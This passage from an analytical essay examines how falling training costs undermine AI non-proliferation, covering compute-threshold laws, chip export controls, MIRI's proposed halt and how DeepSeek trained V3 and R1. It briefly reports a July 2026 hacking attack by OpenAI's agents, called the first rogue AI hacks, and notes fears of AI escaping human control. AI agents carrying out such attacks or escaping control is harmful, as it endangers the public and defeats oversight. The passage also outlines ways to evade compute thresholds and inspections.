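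The ninefold fall from $672 to $73 must have come almost entirely from software, algorithms and data, because both runs used H100s and the hourly price of the chip hardly changed. However, the 2024 run used a different test to decide when it had matched GPT-2. Over the whole seven years, hardware accounts for a factor of roughly 12, or about 1.4 per year, and everything else for a factor of nearly 50, or about 1.7 per year. The hardware rate agrees well with the longer record, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades.

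A government that restricts exports of new chips can slow the fall in training costs that comes from better hardware in the countries it targets, but it has no comparable control over a better training recipe that someone has published.

### How long a price barrier lasts

The same arithmetic gives a general rule for how long cost alone keeps a model out of reach. Suppose a training run costs C0 today and the price of an equally capable model falls by a factor r each year. After t years it costs C0 / r^t. Setting this equal to the budget B of some smaller group and solving for t gives

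t = ln(C0 / B) / ln(r)

OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A group with $1 million could afford the same training once its cost had fallen 100-fold (C0/B = 100). If the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, as GPT-2's did, that takes about five years (ln 100 / ln 2.5 ≈ 4.6/0.92). If it falls by a factor of 5 a year (r = 5), it takes a little under three.

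The delay grows with the logarithm of the original training cost, so expensive models do not stay exclusive for much longer than cheap ones. If the original run had cost ten times as much, the delay would be two and a half years longer at r = 2.5 and less than a year and a half longer at r = 5. The delay depends far more on r, and estimates of r vary widely.

### Estimates of the yearly factor

GPT-2's factor of 2.5 a year seems low compared with other price records. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. They also cite Mosaic's 2022 claim to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, a factor of about 3.2 a year.

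Most researchers count operations instead of dollars, so their estimates leave out savings from cheaper hardware. The standard reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fits a statistical model to data on language models released from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

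Studies of newer models find much larger yearly reductions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median around 10, but its authors call the method "quite unreliable" because they had so few data points. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) was published by MIRI, an institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least computation so far. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average that relies on the author's judgement is about 60-fold.

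MIRI's analysis concerns catching up to a level somebody else has already reached, which is the right quantity for judging how fast a capability spreads. But followers in those years could buy access to the leading models and use distillation, which can save a great deal of computation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. If a developer withheld a model completely, so that nobody could query it, followers would lose this shortcut and might take considerably longer than the recent record suggests.

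Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now doubts its precision. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he says the study wrongly assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A critic thinks the true rate could be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected. But the older estimates also miss most of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Companies also tune models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and that new algorithms contribute less than people assumed.

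### Small builders gain less

Earlier work by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raises a deeper problem: the factor may depend on how much computation the builder has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they looked for the sources of the gains measured by Ho and colleagues, which multiply to about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10.

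They then compared the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a looser accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating this pattern to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. For very small runs, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

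This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations and the 2023 budgets were over ten thousand times larger. The researchers also did not test better data. But if they are right, a constant r overstates how soon the smallest groups could afford to train a given model. As the computation needed for a fixed ability shrinks, later improvements apply to smaller runs, where they have less effect. The cost of training the $100 million model might fall to $1 million roughly on schedule, then take longer than the formula predicts to fall to $10,000.

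GPT-2's training cost shows no such slowdown. It fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year up to 2024 and by a factor of at least 3 a year afterwards. But much of the recent work went into tuning one small model for a public contest, and Karpathy found that settings tuned on smaller models did not carry over to larger ones.

The table applies the formula to five of the estimates to show how long the cost of training a $100 million model would take to fall to $1 million. It assumes that cheaper hardware cuts costs by a further factor of 1.4 a year.

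| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation | Years to reach $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models with unchanged data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | 5.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large training budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 4.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, 2026 | 10-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.0 to 1.5 |

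A government planning around such a barrier might therefore have almost six years to build defences, or only one.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. If advances depend on scale in this way, controls on chips would also mean that a country short of them discovers fewer advances itself, although it could still use whatever others published.

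### Followers catch up while leaders move on

Falling training costs help everyone who trains models, including the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple mathematical model. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which depends on the available hardware. Those operations yield a performance of f_a(f_h(i)), which depends on the algorithms. As hardware and algorithms improve over time, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money, so more people can do it, which they call the access effect. A fixed amount of money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

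They illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large developer is the first to reach some new capability X. A few years later the company can afford it, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large developer has new capabilities that neither of the others can match.

In practice the leaders' budgets have grown as well. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and, on a cautious estimate, 3 from algorithms to get a roughly tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". A follower with a fixed budget benefits only from hardware and algorithms, which together give 4.5-fold growth a year. The leader's advantage in effective compute therefore grows 2.5-fold a year, even as everything the leader could do a few years ago becomes cheap.

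Each side of the non-proliferation debate relies on one of these effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that costs keep falling for everyone is the access effect, which means a given dangerous ability will spread unless something other than cost prevents it. Those who want to supervise a few large developers can point to the performance effect, because new dangers will usually appear first in those developers' models. Pilz and colleagues accept both points. They say that oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they want developers to test for dangerous abilities early and tell governments what they find, so that defenders can use the time before others catch up.

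How much a continuing lead protects people depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, a company with a better model can search for flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. A lead may protect less in biology, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a worse one. An attacker whose model is good enough to design a pathogen could therefore do harm however far ahead the best model is.

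The lead also loses value where performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress made little difference. GPT-2 may have been near a similar ceiling, because doubling the size of the model hardly raised its text's credibility scores. A propagandist with the smaller version could already produce text almost as convincing as OpenAI's. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that returns to scale diminish. If so, leads in AI abilities generally would lose value in the same way.

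Some dangerous models may never be expensive to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone develop a bioweapon, and training costs would offer little protection against them. Training costs also offer no protection against someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights.

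### What the price of a training run leaves out

GPT-2 is weak evidence about expensive models. Many companies and universities could have afforded its $43,000 training cost on the day OpenAI announced it. The Brown release came six months later because people needed time to collect data, adapt code and decide to publish, and the price did not need to fall first. Almost nobody outside the large developers could start work immediately on a $100 million model, so withholding it should gain more time. The stakes would also be higher, and the limited harm from GPT-2 is no guide to what such a model would do if misused.

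The price of the final run also omits most of what a developer spends. Karpathy's $73 pays for three hours of computing, but not for failed experiments, his own time, the work of the many volunteers whose improvements he adopted or the preparation of the filtered dataset he used. Large developers spend much more on such things. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for their models. The same gap between the cost of a final run and that of a whole research programme later caused confusion in the debate about DeepSeek's training cost.

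Whether a follower has to bear these costs depends on what the leaders publish. Anybody can now rent a machine and run Karpathy's script without repeating his research. The Brown students were in a similar position, because OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper and another team had released code for a closely related model. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed almost nothing about the architecture, data or algorithms. Rivals must then rediscover the methods or hire people who know them. The formula assumes that everyone shares in each improvement, so it overestimates how fast these rivals can catch up. Keeping methods secret may therefore delay them more than the cost of computing does.

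Using a model costs money too, though far less than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on only a few. Someone who wants to flood social media must pay for every message, so running costs somewhat limit mass misuse. They are a much smaller obstacle to someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen. Newer models can improve their results by working on a problem for longer, so a dangerous ability that depended on very long runs might remain confined to large clusters for a while.

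Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to preserve the option of halting AI development, and he sees falling training costs as one of the main threats to that option. A limit on training compute has to be lowered as algorithms improve. If one consumer graphics card could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, he expects that controlling AI through computing power would become infeasible. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so he concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would also require restrictions on AI research, which inspectors might check by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Such restrictions would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and they are close to the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predict.

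## Laws that use training compute as the threshold

Since 2023, several governments have identified powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. One difficulty with such laws is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much harm a model could do, which would be the ideal measure for a regulator, and a model's abilities can't be tested until it exists. Developers do know the training compute in advance, because large runs are expensive and they plan them carefully. They can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, or from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by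 the number of chips and weeks gives the run's total compute.

Training compute is related to danger only through a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute generally predict text more accurately, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

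Supporters still favour training compute as the threshold because of its practical advantages. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but cannot easily cut training compute without making the model worse. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the developer's code or data. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold in that range also spares academics and most startups.

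### Four measures and their present status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The company did not need permission to train or release a model. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

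Trump's order of June 2026 drops training compute as the test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials are to identify "covered frontier models" by their hacking ability, using classified benchmarks. Developers can volunteer these models for a 30-day government review before giving other trusted partners access. Hacking ability is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but officials can test it only once a model exists and its developer agrees to take part.

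California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have gone further than Biden's order. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers' two main duties would have been to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. If they failed and such harm followed, the state attorney general could have sued. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their direct control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

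A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places fuller duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties: publishing a safety framework and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the framework must explain, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. But Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) points out that no Californian law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

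New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government may override them all. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would suspend state laws on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it in Congress. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

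The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and imposes heavier duties. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it, evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as the number of users. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

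### The veto of SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. On this view, a model that drafts party invitations should not face the same rules as one that helps to run a power grid. Howard's argument for regulating deployment instead of release rests on the same distinction.

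The distinction works well for lending or hiring, where a business chooses the setting and a regulator can inspect it. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because the user creates the high-risk setting and will not declare it. Rules based on deployment can also reach far more people. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

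Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. This is a good objection to relying on compute, but it applies just as much to SB 53, which also applies regardless of where a system is deployed. The two bills differ mostly in the burden they place on developers. SB 53 requires developers to disclose their precautions, but drops the earlier bill's new liability for failing to take them.

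### Counting the operations in DeepSeek-V3

A rule of thumb gives the compute for training a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. When the model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six for each token.

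The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported that its open-weight model V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is therefore

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that in California's. It could have trained the model on three times as much text and stayed just below 10^25. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models, and Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra among the models that outsiders estimated to be above the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate a model like V3, but it would have to notice the model and make a case for designating it.

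The design of V3 also shows how much a careless definition of training compute would matter. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into parts, only a few of which are used for any given token. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. The smaller figure, which counts only the active parameters, is correct because idle parts perform no operations.

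Officials must also decide which stages of training to count. A recital in the AI Act suggests including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent in 2024 and other companies often did it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report later estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for all training after the main run. Either method leaves DeepSeek's models of that generation below the threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, at about 4 × 10^24.

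### A threshold that should both fall and rise

Suppose the EU's threshold of 10^25 correctly identified the models to worry about in 2024. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and that the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 each year. The table compares what happens if regulators keep the threshold fixed with what happens if they lower it to keep covering the same abilities.

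| Years later | Compute originally needed to match a model just under a fixed 10^25 | Threshold that tracks the same ability | Cost of a run at that falling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | $7 million |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $400,000 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 | $22,000 |
| 6 | 7 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^22 | $1,300 |

After four years, the fixed threshold exempts models that would once have needed eight times the compute named in the American laws. The falling threshold covers anyone with $22,000 to spend, including many university groups and hobbyists. The real figures could be very different, because estimates of the yearly gain vary widely and small runs may benefit less.

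A fixed threshold can miss some dangerous models and still end up covering too many, because the leading companies spend more on training each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Heim and Koessler's discussion suggests that whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU's law refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so they think its threshold should rise as those models improve. A rising threshold suits a government that wants early warning of new dangers. Non-proliferation requires keeping a known ability, such as designing pathogens, away from most people, so a government with that goal has to lower the threshold. They add that algorithmic progress sets only the fastest rate at which the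 threshold might have to fall. It could fall more slowly, or even rise, if society becomes better at withstanding attacks.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She finds no scientific justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She argues that scaling laws can predict how well a model will guess the next word much more reliably than they can predict when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

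Her evidence that size is a poor guide comes mostly from a public leaderboard of open models. In about two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from roughly 39 to 77 per cent. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons use parameter counts rather than training compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. Still, they show that better data and methods can make up for having far fewer parameters.

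Her more direct example is Biden's lower threshold for biological models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a relative threshold, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 per cent of the median. Regulators could examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures, which would keep their workload predictable. But they would be selecting models by rank regardless of what the models can do, so they would not examine one in the middle of the list even if it had a dangerous ability that was new two years earlier.

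Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They want compute to serve as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely. Evaluations of those models would then determine which precautions their developers must take. Other laws use thresholds this way. The EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users, although the number of users does not prove that a platform is harmful. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats a threshold as an imprecise way to select models for closer attention. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers were likely to appear in such models.

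The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers can run the tests and be released from further duties. It is weaker for dangerous models below it, because nobody has to test them. That gap is acceptable for a while if the filter is meant to catch new dangers at the frontier, but not if it is meant to stop existing dangers from spreading, since the models that spread them will usually be trained with less compute.

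### Time to think, small models and scattered chips

In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more computation at the time of use, and this computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the much smaller o1-mini, which the bill almost certainly would not have covered, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

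*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a model below the threshold might match one above it if it runs for long enough. But the gains have limits, and someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to make good use of most of it without a lot more research. Legislators could also count the computation used to run a model, but the total would then depend on what each customer did with the model, so the law would come close to regulating use.

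Distillation is another way for small models to stay below the threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a distilled model can be nearly as capable as the original with fewer than 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning takes even less compute, typically under 1 per cent of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Thresholds may even encourage these methods, since they give developers one more reason to use less compute, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out. Many small models can also work together as agents on parts of one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens of them are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

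Decentralised training, in which chips at many sites work on the same model, mainly makes a threshold harder to check. Biden's order required owners to report large computing clusters, but a cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre, joined by very fast links and together able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full capacity, one such cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Two sites just below the limit could have shared the work without either owner having to report a cluster. The developer would still have had to report the model, but officials would have lost an independent way to learn of it.

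Hooker warns that tracing a training run may be impossible when the hardware belongs to many participants who use methods that protect their privacy. Cloud companies would also struggle to verify the total compute, because each would see only its own part. A developer has little reason to go to such trouble to avoid a disclosure law like SB 53, but would have much more reason to do so if the law banned the run.

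### What a lasting limit would require

Scher and colleagues at MIRI fear that AI far more capable than humans would escape control and cause human extinction. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using models that already existed. The ban would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, the latter of which took about 5 × 10^24 operations.

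To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. It would look for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and espionage. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to confirm that operators were running old models, not training new ones.

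The limit of 16 chips leaves some room for evasion. If each chip performed about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A hundred such groups, each in a separate building, could in principle reach 10^24 in a week with about $50 million of hardware, if they could exchange data fast enough. Such a run would break the agreement, but inspectors at the monitored facilities would not see it.

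Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if everyone complied. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, an unmonitored training run of 10^22 operations would, in a little over four years, produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 operations in 2025. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner, without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

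Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict AI research, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would prohibit work that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and if a project continued, the coalition could take stronger measures to disrupt it.

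This answers the dilemma, because the threshold doesn't have to fall if nobody improves the algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan lacks political support, would give up useful technology and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk of extinction justifies it. They also concede that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more invasive.

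### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep the duties on frontier developers but stop using the model to determine which developers they cover. Their example statute covers any person or company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They leave open what the duties would be, which could range from publishing information about risky activities to the close supervision that nuclear power stations face. Financial regulators already regulate the company as a whole, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in one can spread to the rest.

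If the trigger were a company's spending, regulators would not have to decide whether a failed training run counts toward a compute total or when a modified model becomes a new one. The rules could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model's properties, such as careless protection of a secret algorithm, a disloyal employee or a risky internal use. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts and banking regulators have long experience treating such groups as one business.

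Which developers a law covers still matters less than what it requires of them. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, called this omission a mistake. SB 53 was written for developers like OpenAI, so a spending threshold would not have closed the gap. According to Moses, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside the companies and kill switches. A kill switch requirement would revive part of SB 1047.

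The entity approach largely avoids the dilemma when the aim is to supervise the leading developers. The biggest developers stay above the threshold as training gets cheaper, because they spend their savings on larger projects, and a high threshold exempts small groups. But the approach does little to stop capabilities from spreading. The example statute would impose no duties on a company that spends $50 million to reproduce last year's best model, or on someone who downloads the result.

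Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this, writing that "we do not have any very good answer" if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think a separate regime might work while only a few firms can build such models, but they do not expect the number to stay small. Strict rules on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt the rules would work without intensive international cooperation. They most confidently support heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, probably with the help of the most advanced models.

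## DeepSeek: building a strong model under chip export controls

Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material, so they should be the easiest part to restrict. If a government cannot restrict chips, it has little hope of restricting weights or methods. The United States has limited sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, two open-weight models that came close to the best American ones.

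### Four years of changing rules

The first rules applied to chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips at very high speeds. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections but nearly the same calculation speed, and sold it to China legally. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed as a criterion, so the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit the new limits.

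The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of certain model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The administration blocked sales of the H20 that spring and allowed them again in the summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

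Under all these rules, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in another country, a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* calls simple. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the successor to the bureau that once controlled encryption, took until 19 November 2026 to close most of this gap. BIS (2026) said in its press release that it aimed to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

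Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. BIS also formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

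### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the additional cost of turning V3's base model into R1. The table combines the two costs.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
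| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

This is the cost of one training run using the finished design. DeepSeek explicitly excluded its earlier research and the trial runs comparing designs, algorithms and data. The budget also omits salaries and hardware purchases. Buying 2,048 chips at about $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025, would have cost more than $60 million. The two published budgets also depend on each other, because DeepSeek used answers from a model in the R1 series to help finish V3, and V3's budget leaves out the cost of training that model.

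Within those limits, the figure is plausible. V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations over 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about a third of an H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Well-run training projects commonly reach that share of peak speed, so DeepSeek would not have needed a hidden cluster to train V3 in the reported time.

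### Getting more out of slower chips

DeepSeek reduced the computation mainly through V3's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only eight of many small "expert" networks. This saves time only if the experts share the work evenly. Otherwise, chips with less work must wait for those that hold overloaded experts. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the scores used to select experts after every training step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones, so that later tokens shifted to the underused experts.

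DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. Because 8-bit numbers cover only a narrow range, a single extreme value can sharply reduce the precision of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale and added up intermediate results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit numbers.

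Communication between chips was harder to make efficient. The experts sit on different chips, and DeepSeek found that moving data between machines would take about as long as the calculations. Its engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for moving data, so about 15 per cent of each chip did no training arithmetic. Some of that loss would have occurred with H100s too, but waste mattered more with the H800's slower connections.

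For R1, the savings came from a simpler way of learning by trial and error. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer i a reward r_i, which for a mathematics problem depended mainly on whether the result was correct. The training algorithm then calculated

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

and made answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If four answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The standard method needs another model, usually of similar size, to estimate how good each answer is. Comparing the answers with one another makes that model unnecessary.

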